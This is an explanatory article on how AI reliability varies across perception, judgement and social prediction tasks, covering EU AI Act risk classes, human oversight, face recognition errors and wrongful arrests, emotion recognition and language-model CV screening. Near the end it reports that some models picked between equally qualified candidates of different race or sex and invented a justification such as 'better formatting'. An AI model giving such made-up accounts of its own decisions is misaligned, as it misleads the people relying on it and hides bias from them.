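# How AI reliability differs by type of task, and how risk classification decides where AI may be used under human oversight

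## Task types, reliability and risk classes: the basic ideas

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term for many techniques used for very different tasks, and a good record at one task is a poor guide to performance on another. Software that finds tumours on scans may be useless for choosing employees. As hospitals, employers and police forces adopted AI, lawmakers began to classify its uses by the harm they could do and to require human oversight of the riskier ones. The difficulty of a task is separate from the harm an error would do, though public debate often confuses the two.

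The AI Act, the European Union's law on AI systems, treats software that analyses faces differently depending on its use. A phone unlocks when the face in front of its camera matches the one its owner stored, and the European Commission, in its examples of how to apply the Act, leaves this use outside the "high-risk" category. Police can run the same kind of comparison after trouble at a football match, checking faces in footage of the crowd against a database to find a suspect, and the Commission classes that as high-risk. The Act bans employers from using software to infer from employees' expressions whether they are bored or angry, except for medical or safety reasons.

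Accuracy explains only part of this. The AI Act's preamble gives the lawmakers' reasons in numbered recitals. According to *Recital 17*, the Act spares phone unlocking because it has a "minor impact" on fundamental rights compared with systems that can process the faces of many people who take no active part. An owner whose phone fails to recognise them can type in a code, whereas a wrong match in a police database can send officers to the wrong address. *Recital 44* bases the ban on inferring emotions at work on both reliability and the effect on people. The science is doubtful and the systems have "limited reliability", because people express emotion differently across cultures and situations, and employees have little power to object. Employees' lack of power matters a good deal here. In the Commission's examples, software that infers anger from a call centre customer's voice is high-risk,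 so a company may use it if it meets certain requirements. Making the same inference about the employee on the call is banned, although the science is equally doubtful in both cases.

### Three kinds of task

An often-repeated way of sorting tasks by difficulty comes from Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, who presented it at MIT in November 2019 (Hulette, 2021). His *How to recognize AI snake oil* divides AI applications into three groups and gives a reason for each.

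Perception tasks involve recognising what is in an image, a sound or another signal, such as which song is playing, which words someone spoke, or whether a scan shows disease. Narayanan judged that AI matched or exceeded human accuracy on every perception task he listed. He attributed this to the tasks having a *ground truth*, an answer that a test can treat as correct. Two photographs either show the same person or they do not, so software can learn the difference from enough labelled pairs. He worried that face recognition would keep getting more accurate.

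Judgement tasks ask for an evaluation of a person, a text or a situation. Narayanan's examples included filtering spam, grading essays and detecting hate speech. He rated AI on these tasks as "far from perfect, but improving", and thought some error inevitable because "reasonable people can disagree about the correct decision". He and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor later developed the argument in *A sneak peek into the book*. A social media company can train software on millions of its moderators' past decisions, and the software will reproduce the line those moderators drew between acceptable and unacceptable posts. Drawing the line is the hard part, because more data does not settle disagreements about values and new cases keep arising that nobody considered when drawing it.

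The last group is social prediction, which means forecasting what a particular person will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or an applicant will do well in a job. Narayanan called these uses "fundamentally dubious" because nobody can predict the future. Narayanan and Kapoor added that people unexpectedly lose jobs or win lotteries, and that a small event, such as one visit to an emergency room, can have larger effects through the bills that follow. Narayanan also claimed that, for social outcomes, AI is not substantially better than a manual score built from a few facts, much like penalty points on a driving licence. He said he would change his mind if contrary evidence appeared.

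A forecast about a defendant can be scored two years later, when the record shows whether there has been a new arrest. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that social prediction has no ground truth, because the outcome has not happened yet, therefore holds only when the forecast is made. Waiting will not settle a disputed decision about hate speech in the same way. The more persistent problem with prediction is that the records show arrests rather than offences. As Narayanan pointed out, a tool sold as predicting reoffending in fact predicts re-arrest, so some of its apparent accuracy may come from predicting whom the police will arrest.

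The task type also depends on which part of a product is being classified. Narayanan opened his talk with a system that scored job applicants from a 30-second video, using body language and speech patterns. Detecting a gesture is perception, but turning gestures into a score for job suitability is social prediction, and he described the product as "essentially an elaborate random number generator". The software that infers a worker's mood also starts with a perception step, which may work well, and then infers something the camera cannot record. A vendor could truthfully advertise the accuracy of the first step without ever testing the second.

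Narayanan himself called the division "incomplete & crude but useful". He drew it up three years before the release of ChatGPT, when most AI products did one job each. A current language model can transcribe an interview, grade the answers and estimate the applicant's chances of success in a single session, so the division still applies to tasks but no longer to whole systems. Narayanan kept his view of prediction after ChatGPT appeared, telling an interviewer for Princeton University's *AI hope versus hype* (2023) that AI's ability to predict the future "is not improving". Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their 2024 book, *AI Snake Oil*, that progress in the newer systems that generate text and images was genuine but the product was still immature and unreliable.

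Popular accounts reduce the scheme to the claim that AI is mature at perception and immature at judging people. This version is cruder than the original because it merges judgement with prediction and treats a high test score as proof of maturity. It is best taken as a hypothesis to be checked against evidence since 2019.

### Capability, reliability and maturity

*Capability* is what a system can do in tests, usually reported as an average success rate. *Reliability* is how consistently and predictably it performs across repeated runs, changed conditions and different groups of people. *Maturity* is how far the capability has been shown to hold up outside the laboratory, in the conditions of its intended use.

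Suppose an insurer tests two programs that read claim forms, and each gets 90 out of 100 forms right. Program A misreads the same ten on every run, all of them handwritten. Program B misreads a different ten each time, with no pattern anyone can find. Their capability is equal, but the insurer can send handwritten forms to a clerk and let Program A process the rest, whereas with Program B a clerk has to check every form. Neither program is mature yet, because the test forms were clean scans and customers send in photographs of crumpled paper.

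*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. An average success rate does not distinguish predictable failures from random ones, or a formatting slip from the deletion of somebody's files. The paper treats reliability as independent of capability, so a weaker system can be highly reliable within its limits and a stronger one can be erratic. Maturity differs from both because it depends on evidence. A program can become mature without any change to its code, once enough people have tried it in the conditions where it will be used.

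The legal vocabulary only partly overlaps with this. Article 3 of the AI Act defines a system's performance as its "ability to achieve its intended purpose". The intended purpose is the use that the provider (the body that develops the system or markets it under its own name) specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. This standard is more demanding than a benchmark score because it ties performance to a stated context of use. The same article defines testing in real-world conditions but does not define reliability.

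### Kinds of error

A system that sorts cases into "yes" and "no" can go wrong in two ways. A *false positive* is a "yes" that should have been a "no", as when the stadium search flags an innocent spectator. A *false negative* is a "no" that should have been a "yes", as when the suspect walks past the camera without being flagged. Most systems have an adjustable threshold, and moving it to reduce one kind of error increases the other. Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each error does. On a phone, a false negative is a nuisance, while a false positive lets a stranger in. At the stadium, a false positive may mean that police detain someone who has done nothing.

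The proportion of alarms that are false depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of cases in which the thing being looked for is present. If a crowd of 50,000 includes five wanted people, and a system finds all five but wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, it will produce about fifty false alarms along with the five correct ones. Roughly ten alarms in eleven will then point at the wrong person, even if the software is excellent by laboratory standards. The low base rate is one reason why searching a crowd is harder than unlocking a phone, where the person holding the device is nearly always its owner.

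Error rates also change with conditions. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it processes in use. It occurs, for example, when a face matcher developed on passport photographs is used on grainy footage shot at night. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes a fatal case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the road against a bright sky. Such lighting and obstacles were rare in the system's training data.

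Some systems state how confident they are in each answer. *Calibration* is how closely that confidence matches how often the answers are right. If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. As Rabanser and colleagues noted, poor calibration leads people either to trust a system too much or to take cases away from it unnecessarily. Calibration alone is not enough. A tool that gave every defendant the average chance of re-arrest would be perfectly calibrated but could not show which defendants were more likely to be re-arrested.

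### Risk classes and human oversight

A *risk class* is a category that a law or policy assigns to a system, and it determines the duties that apply. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) illustrated the reasoning behind such classes by contrasting an application that suggests an unsuitable book with one that misdiagnoses a cancer, and concluded that the first could be supervised less. The AI Act has four levels, from banned practices down to uses of minimal risk.

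Article 3 of the AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. More frequent errors make harm more likely, but a system's risk class depends on its intended purpose, not its error rate. A system for finding suspects in camera footage is high-risk whether it errs once in a thousand comparisons or once in a million, so its provider cannot get it off the list of high-risk uses by proving a lower error rate. Lawmakers did consider errors when they wrote that list. According to *Recital 54*, they included remote face identification because inaccuracies can bias its results and lead to discrimination, for instance by age or ethnicity.

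For high-risk systems one of the duties is *human oversight*, the arrangements by which people can understand, monitor, override or stop an AI system. The Commission's 2019 paper distinguished three forms of it, under names that are still in common use:

- **Human-in-the-loop:** a person takes part in every decision. An officer has to confirm each match before anyone acts on it.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** the system runs by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. A bank's software blocks suspicious payments, and an analyst watches and can release them.
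- **Human-in-command:** people decide when and how to use the system, and whether to use it at all. A city council may decide that its cameras will not run face matching.

Even then, the Commission conceded that human intervention in every decision is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable".

People use these terms loosely, so *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposed a test to separate "in the loop" from "on the loop". If the person does nothing, they are in the loop if no decision is made and on the loop if the decision goes ahead anyway. An official who must sign every decision is in the loop, even if they sign everything unread. An official who has thirty seconds to veto a decision is on the loop. Timing matters too, because a weekly review of the logs can improve later decisions but comes too late for the person whose claim the system has already refused.

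None of these positions guarantees useful oversight, and the EDPS warned that adding a person "does not inherently ensure better outcomes". Someone who accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it shows *automation bias*, and the decision is then effectively automatic. *Article 14* of the AI Act therefore requires providers to build high-risk systems so that overseers can understand a system's capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or stop the system. Two competent people must also separately confirm a remote face identification before the user acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for the police. *Article 14* takes effect for uses such as face identification on 2 December 2027.

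An officer confirming matches at the stadium would do the job very differently if they knew that ten in eleven alarms are false, and a council considering the system would want to know this before buying it. Oversight therefore depends on facts about performance that the risk class does not record. How well do current systems perform at perception, judgement and social prediction, now that a single model can attempt all three? And do the risk classes and oversight requirements reflect that performance?

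## Recognising images, speech and faces

AI's record is strongest on perception tasks, largely because developers can check whether a system got the answer right. Labelled examples are also plentiful, since captions on news photographs already name the people shown. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes one training set of ten million images showing about 100,000 public figures, whereas nobody could collect that many agreed verdicts on job applicants. Developers can also count a system's errors, which lets them rank rival methods and drop the weaker ones. The first fully automatic face recogniser, which Takeo Kanade built about fifty years ago, compared the positions of landmarks such as the corners of the mouth. In US government tests over the past few decades, face recognition error rates have roughly halved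 every two years.

Speech recognition has a similar measure, the *word error rate*. A tester compares the software's transcript with a careful human one, adds up the words that the software replaced, dropped or inserted, and divides the total by the number of words spoken. This average can hide poor results for some speakers. Suppose a recogniser gets 5% of words wrong for nine speakers in ten and 40% wrong for the tenth, who has a stammer or an accent that was rare in the training recordings. The overall rate is 8.5%, which seems acceptable, but the tenth speaker can hardly use the software. The measure also gives every word equal weight, so losing "not" from a patient's statement counts the same as losing "well".

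An AI's reading of a medical scan takes longer to check, because it may take a biopsy or years of follow-up to establish whether a shadow was a tumour. Two radiologists can also label the same image differently. A program that did well on one hospital's archived images may have learned quirks of that hospital's scanners, so its performance at another hospital is uncertain. Trials in working clinics, such as Sweden's MASAI trial of AI in breast screening, are therefore better evidence than scores on archived images.

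Multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, add a further difficulty because the tasks they do badly are often easy for people. Leading models in 2024 could describe a busy photograph fluently but still miscount the points where two lines crossed. Anyone who needs software to count pills or read a gauge should test that exact task on the current version, because neither an older version's failure nor a fluent description is enough to show whether it can do the task.

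Face recognition deserves more attention than any of these because it has been publicly tested for decades and its failures have led to court cases.

### From photograph to match

Face recognition software first finds the face in a photograph. A neural network then converts the face into a list of numbers, called a *template*. The software compares two templates to calculate a similarity score, and reports a match if the score reaches a preset threshold.

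Developers train the network on pairs of photographs, adjusting its parameters to raise the score when both show the same person and lower it when they do not. The network learns to tell faces apart in general, so it can compare people who were never in the training data. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) points out that software that guesses someone's sex or emotional state from a single photograph works differently. Two widely cited studies of errors on Black women tested programs that guess sex, and critics later used them as evidence against face recognition.

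The reliability of face recognition depends as much on the confidence threshold as on the network. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition software, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80% rather than the 99% that Amazon's documentation recommended for police work. The ACLU replied that a default that produced such results was dangerous. Both arguments have merit. The percentages are also easy to misread, because a similarity score is not the probability that two photographs show the same person.

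### One comparison or a million

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit voluntarily. It separates *verification*, which compares one photograph with another, from *identification*, which searches for a face in a *gallery* of stored photographs. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) defines two error rates for each, as follows.

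| | Verification (one-to-one) | Identification (one-to-many) |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do these two photographs show the same person? | Is this person in the gallery? |
| False positives | *False match rate* (FMR): the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold | *False positive identification rate* (FPIR): the share of searches for people absent from the gallery that return anyone at or above the threshold |
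| False negatives | *False non-match rate* (FNMR): the share of comparisons of the same person that score below the threshold | *False negative identification rate* (FNIR): the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return them at or above the threshold |

A search gives the software as many chances to go wrong as there are entries in the gallery. If it compares the new photograph with each of N entries, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is:

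FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

Suppose a face recognition system has a false match rate of one in a million and searches a gallery of a million people that doesn't include the person in the photograph. Each comparison has a 0.999999 chance of correctly finding no match, so the chance that all million do so is 0.999999 to the power of a million, or about 0.37. The search therefore has about a 63% chance of returning at least one wrong person, even though the same setting would let only one in a million strangers unlock a phone.

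A small gallery makes each person much less likely to trigger a false alarm, but the total also depends on how many people pass the camera. In NIST's example, a casino uses the same one-in-a-million setting with a gallery of 500 known cheats, so an honest visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of triggering an alarm. With 10,000 visitors a day, the casino should expect about five false alarms.

Operators of large galleries usually compensate by raising the threshold, which makes them miss more true matches. Some search algorithms do not follow the formula. They adjust each score to the rest of the gallery, or use an index to avoid making every comparison, and their false alarm rate can stay roughly flat as the gallery grows. One-to-one results therefore do not reliably predict how a search product will behave, and NIST advises testing searches separately.

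### The latest test results

The best algorithms are now very accurate on good photographs. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the leader in NIST's verification test on 30 March 2026 failed to match two mugshots of the same person about once in 500 attempts, at a false match rate of one in a million. The report also gives 2025 results for searches of a gallery of 1.6 million mugshots. The best algorithm returned a wrong person in about one in 300 searches for someone who wasn't in the gallery, and missed about one in 2,000 of the people who were. Under the formula above, the one-in-300 rate corresponds to one false match in roughly 530 million comparisons, a far stricter standard than in the 63% example.

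The newest search results come from an August announcement by a vendor, IDEMIA Public Security (2026). The company said that its algorithm had come first in NIST's search of 12 million mugshot identities, and that its errors on border photographs had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The announcement gives no absolute error rates, so it is better evidence of continued progress than of how many errors remain.

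More than 350 algorithms have entered the verification test. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported on one that ranked 112th on border photographs. It missed about 1.1% of true matches at a false match rate of one in a million. That may be good enough for a guarded door, but a buyer who has read only about the top-ranked algorithms would expect better.

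### Differences by region of birth, age and sex

Face recognition errors are more common in some demographic groups than in others. Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms on 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, whereas false negative rates usually differed by less than a factor of three. On high-quality photographs, false positives were most common among people born in East Africa, West Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. They were also more common among women than men, and among children and the elderly than among middle-aged adults. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training photographs explains much of the pattern.

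Large gains in accuracy since then have not closed the gap. The Federation of American Scientists analysed NIST's verification data from March 2025 and found that the ten best algorithms produced, on average, about 23 times as many false matches for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans. The false match rate for women was about 4.6 times the rate for men. For the best algorithm, the rate ranged from about one in 15,000 comparisons among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 to about one in 50 among West African women over 65.

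Those two extremes deserve some caution because they come from narrow groups with less data, and a few visa photographs filed under the wrong name could inflate the higher figure. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company said privately that racial differences in practice are closer to a factor of 1.5. The scientist has an interest in a low figure, and NIST's false match rates rest on more than a billion comparisons. But NIST's photographs differ from those the company's customers use, so both figures could be right about their own data.

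The two kinds of error also need different remedies. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false negatives depend heavily on the quality of the photograph. Poor lighting can leave dark skin underexposed, and a badly adjusted camera photographs very tall people at an angle. Better photography helps with both problems. False positives occur even between excellent portraits, because some algorithms give higher similarity scores to strangers from certain groups, and most systems apply one fixed threshold to everybody. NIST advises setting the threshold for whichever group has the highest false positive rate, although this increases false negatives overall.

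In a search, the make-up of the gallery can widen the gap. NIST describes an algorithm that returned a wrong person in about one in 16 searches for East Asian women, compared with one in 1,300 for Eastern European men, an eightyfold difference. The gallery held more than five times as many East Asian women as Eastern European men, so each search for an East Asian woman had more possible lookalikes. Adjusting for this reduces the difference to roughly fifteenfold. For another algorithm in the same test, no group's rate was more than three times that for Eastern European women, so large gaps are avoidable, and buyers can find out in advance which products have them.

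### From test photographs to the street

NIST's test photographs are mostly posed or at least taken with the subject facing a camera. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the best mugshot algorithm missed about one person in 30 when matching kiosk pictures against visa photographs, roughly 18 times its error rate on mugshots. Surveillance footage is harder still, but no comparable score exists for it because no large collection of such footage comes with reliable identities and demographic details.

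Police in Western Australia ended a five-month trial in October 2026 in which cameras on or near marked police vehicles compared passing faces with a list of people of interest. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), which retells a Guardian report, gives nine incorrect alerts from 1,380,882 scanned faces. Police put the error rate at 0.00065%, but the campaign group Civil Liberties Australia disputed how they had calculated it. EconoTimes' *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified* (2026) gives a total of 292 alerts, which means about 3% of alerts were wrong.

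Both percentages are correct, but a passer-by wants to know the chance of a wrongful stop, which was about one in 150,000 per scan, while an officer deciding whether to believe an alert needs the 3% figure. That figure is far lower than the ten in eleven of the imaginary stadium search, mainly because the police system flagged innocent faces far less often. The police commissioner said that nobody was arrested over a false alert, although each one led to an interaction with the person. Neither percentage includes wanted people who walked past undetected, and the police had no way of counting them.

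### Wrongful arrests

Detectives investigating a past crime have traditionally used face recognition software without a threshold. It returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps fifty, for a person to review. If the culprit is not in the database, all fifty are wrong, so the false positive identification rate is 100% by design. The low false alarm rates in NIST's threshold tests don't apply to these searches. Avoiding a misidentification depends on what the investigators do next, and Grother and colleagues noted that people's ability to compare unfamiliar faces is often poor and varies widely.

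By March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests, mostly of Black people, after false facial recognition matches in the United States. In June, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reported more than a dozen linked to the technology. Neither count can be complete, because suspects who never learn that software identified them cannot report it.

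The individual cases show how a weak lead became an arrest:

- **Christopher Gatlin** spent 17 months in jail over an assault. The search used a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, and police steered the victim towards choosing Gatlin, as they later admitted.
- **Robert Williams** was arrested for theft on the strength of a dim surveillance image. With no eyewitness available, police asked an employee of the store's insurer to pick the thief from a set of photographs, and did not check Williams's alibi.
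- **Trevis Williams** was arrested in New York, where police rules treat a match only as a lead. The victim picked him from a line-up, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had first described.
- **Richard Dillon** told Florida police that he had been more than 300 miles from the crime. They used the match to challenge his alibi. Since being cleared, he has joined an ACLU lawsuit against the police department.

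A line-up is weak confirmation of a facial recognition match, because the search has already picked someone who resembles the culprit, perhaps the closest lookalike among millions. A witness who notices the same resemblance adds little. Independent evidence must come from something other than the face, such as phone records, a receipt or the suspect's height.

ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reported that a federal judge in Kentucky ruled in November that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Alain Vizcay Osorio had been arrested for cheque fraud after a face recognition match, and prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he was not at the bank at the time. According to his complaint, the detective's department already allowed matches to be used only as leads. The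 judge refused to dismiss the case, but the court has not yet established whether the detective broke that rule.

### When is a perception task low-risk?

Risk depends on how a perception system is used, though the phrase "low-risk perception task" suggests that it depends on the type of task. The uses below all involve recognising faces, and one vendor could supply the software for all of them. The consequences come from NIST's examples.

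| Use | Whom the system usually sees | If it misses a true match | If it makes a false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming a pharmacist's identity before releasing drugs | The right person | The pharmacist tries again | Someone may obtain drugs by fraud |
| Boarding an aircraft | Passengers on the list | Staff check paper documents | A stowaway or misdirected traveller may board |
| Watching a stadium for people on a list | People not on the list | A wanted person goes unnoticed | Staff or police may act against a bystander |
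| Searching for a suspect after a crime | Possibly someone not in the database | The culprit may escape investigation | Police have to clear an innocent person |

The phrase fits the pharmacy and the boarding gate fairly well. People there cooperate with the camera, nearly all of them are who they claim to be, and the most common error delays them by a minute. False matches still matter, but the few impostors have to turn up in person. At the stadium, hardly anyone is on the list, and a false alarm affects someone who never asked to be scanned.

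Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition under most of the conditions that make it dangerous. From 2012 to 2020 it searched for suspected shoplifters with the technology, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, found that the system had produced thousands of false matches. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the company put poor photographs into its gallery and did not test the system's accuracy or warn staff that alerts could be wrong. Employees followed customers, searched some of them, including an 11-year-old girl, and called the police on others. The commission banned the company from using face recognition in its shops for five years. A better algorithm would have produced fewer false alerts, but employees would still have treated the remaining ones as proof.

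Asking a person to confirm every match is a partial remedy at best. The software tends to fail on pairs of faces that people also find difficult, and people are less accurate with faces of races other than their own. The reviewer needs other information about the case and enough time to use it.

More accurate face recognition software can still lead to more mistakes in total, because people tend to run more searches as it gets better and cheaper. If the false alarm rate halves while the number of searches rises fourfold, twice as many people will be wrongly matched.

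## Judging people and social situations

In a judgement task, the answer a test treats as correct is somebody's opinion. When a social media company tests its moderation software, it compares the software's decisions with its moderators' decisions, and a different moderator might have decided some cases differently. The software's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the moderators agree.

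### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two moderators review the same 1,000 posts. Each passes 700 and removes 300, and they agree on 800, or 80%. Much of that agreement could be chance. If each passed 70% of posts at random, they would still agree on 58%, because they would both pass a given post 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both remove it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3).

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It takes the agreement achieved beyond chance and divides it by the most that was achievable beyond chance:

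κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For ratings on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In the example, kappa is 0.52 even though each moderator passed 100 of the 300 posts that the other removed.

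If the company scored programs against the first moderator's decisions, one that passed every post would score 70%, and one that agreed with those decisions as often as the second moderator did would score 80%. A program that scored 95% would have learned the first moderator's habits, including some that the second moderator disputes. If each label came from one of the two moderators at random, no program's expected score could exceed 90%, because it could match all 800 undisputed labels but on average only half of the 200 disputed ones. An accuracy figure for a judgement task means little without the rate at which the people who supplied the labels agreed with each other and the score of a trivial rule such as "pass everything".

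### Content moderation

Platforms increasingly moderate content by writing their policy in ordinary language and asking a language model to apply it. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested this on reclaimed slurs, insults that the targeted group has adopted for its own use, often with pride. The audit covered four general-purpose language models, four systems built for moderation, and an older scoring tool, Perspective API. Community members had labelled uses of three slurs as reclaimed or derogatory.

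None of the systems reliably agreed with the community members, and all of them did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Whether a system was built for moderation made little difference. These errors matter because removing a reclaimed slur silences the people the rule against slurs should protect. Dorn and colleagues, cited in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), reported in 2024 that language models' detection of harmful speech is also biased against gender-queer dialect.

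A longer policy document may not help much. *Policy Over Purpose* argues that these cases need contextual judgement that a definition cannot supply, since the same word can be friendly or hostile depending on who says it to whom. Irony also depends on context. "Another brave patriot" may be praise under one post and mockery under the next, and software that receives only the comment cannot distinguish the two.

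The choice of labellers also affects the score. Software that copied a company's moderators perfectly would score very well in the company's own tests but could still do badly against the community's labels. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* found that communities' attitudes to reclaimed language also differ.

### Reading emotion from faces

The perception step in emotion recognition, detecting facial movements such as a lowered brow, already worked fairly well some years ago. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that programs matched expert coders of facial movements more than 90% of the time on well-lit, front-facing photographs, but less than 83% on everyday images. The review's main objection was to inferring feelings from those movements, so better detection does not answer it.

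Barrett and colleagues examined the common belief that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a characteristic expression. A scowl can reveal anger only if people scowl fairly often when they are angry and rarely when they are not. In a meta-analysis they cited, which covered 76 studies and 4,487 participants, the expected expression appeared in only 22% of emotional episodes on average, and its strength had a correlation of 0.31 with the measured emotion. There was little evidence on whether the expressions are rare without the emotion, because most studies had not reported how often this happened.

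Social setting is one reason facial expressions are only weakly linked to emotions. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 fighters in one and 25 of 119 in the other showed the smile that supposedly marks genuine happiness. Whether a fighter was interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighter's reported happiness did.

These figures would make a poor basis for monitoring staff. Suppose an office camera checks employees' faces 1,000 times, and they are angry in 50 of those checks. They scowl 22% of the time when angry and 5% of the time otherwise, perhaps because they are concentrating. The camera will record 11 scowls from angry employees and about 48 from employees who are not angry, so roughly four scowls in five will not indicate anger. The 5% is invented, but a vendor would need to know the real figure before selling such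 a product.

Not everyone accepts the review's reading of the evidence. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, updated the meta-analysis and again concluded that the six emotions do not reliably produce their predicted expressions. The average rate of co-occurrence was 0.13 for full expressions and 0.23 when partial ones were included, and the correlation was 0.30. A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It noted that the association was up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and argued that including some of the excluded studies would have made it larger.

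The two sides disagree mostly about what counts as a strong result. A correlation of 0.30 accounts for about 9% of the variation in how strongly people feel an emotion. That is respectable support for a theory about people in general, but it is too weak for an observer to judge reliably what a particular person feels.

A much larger experiment found that the averaged faces of a group predict feelings better than one person's face does. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, recorded 45,231 reactions to 2,185 short videos and asked the viewers what they felt. Some of the researchers work for Hume AI, which sells expression-reading software. One American's face predicted the average American's feelings about a video with a correlation of only 0.26, and in Japan the equivalent figure was 0.14. When the researchers averaged many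 faces, the correlations rose to 0.70 and 0.80. The instructions told participants to use their faces expressively, which probably raised the correlations, and only 61 people took part in Japan. A film studio could learn something from the averaged faces of a test audience, but a manager watching one employee has only the weaker signal.

### Perceived and felt emotion

Recent models agree well with human observers. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) compares models with four psychology experts who rated 2,500 portraits for 40 emotions. Agreement between two experts had a weighted kappa of only 0.20 across all 40 emotions, and 0.47 on the five they agreed on most. On those five, eleven models averaged 0.55 against individual experts, and each model agreed with an expert better than a second expert did.

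The models now outperform the experts by the usual standard. But the portraits came from image generators, so the people in them do not exist and have no feelings to detect. The test therefore measures how a face looks to observers. That may be enough for an animator checking whether a character looks cheerful, but it cannot validate a product that claims to detect what employees feel.

Speakers can rate their own feelings, so researchers can check directly whether a model judges emotion in speech correctly. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained models on observers' ratings of podcast clips and then tested them on unscripted monologues. On an agreement scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is none, an audio model scored 0.48 against observers' ratings of how calm or excited each speaker sounded, but only 0.03 against the speakers' own ratings.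 The observers' ratings did not agree with the speakers' either, so the model had learned to judge speech as human observers do, including their failure to recognize how calm or excited the speakers felt.

Predicting how positive or negative a speaker felt was easier, and most models scored about 0.3. One language model scored 0.8 on the monologues that seemed most personally important to the speakers, but the same model had chosen those monologues. The words people use when discussing something important to them may reveal much more than a neutral face or a passing remark.

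### Screening job applicants

Hiring also lacks an agreed right answer, but here the reason is that recruiters disagree and a company never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by building pairs of CVs in which one candidate was deliberately made better qualified. They generated a CV that met the requirements of each of 186 real job advertisements. They made stronger versions by adding one to three preferred qualifications, and weaker ones by removing one to three required qualifications. They asked nine language models to pick the better candidate or decline to choose.

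The best models were right about 99% of the time when the candidates differed by three qualifications. When they differed by only one, Claude Sonnet 4 was right in 87% or 93% of cases, depending on which model had written the CVs, and GPT-4o-mini in only 50% or 59%. In most errors, the model failed to choose a candidate rather than choosing the weaker one, so a recruiter could review those cases. The average score fell by nine percentage points on real CVs from an internet forum.

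All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and the larger, newer ones did better, so current models may well have closed much of this gap. When two CVs had the same qualifications but suggested different races or sexes, most models also picked one in more than 10% of cases instead of declining to choose. Some invented a reason, such as "better formatting" when the two CVs were formatted much the same.

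Bias has changed direction as models have developed. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, recommended applicants with White-sounding names for a telephone interview 2.1 percentage points more often. An earlier field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large American companies found a gap of 1.6 points. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3 points. Most later models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on race or sex.

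Names can affect decisions even when the gap is near zero. Gao and colleagues found that, among the models released since 2024, changing the name changed the decision in 2% to 15% of pairs. These changes can cancel out across thousands of applicants, but an individual can still miss out on an interview because of their name.

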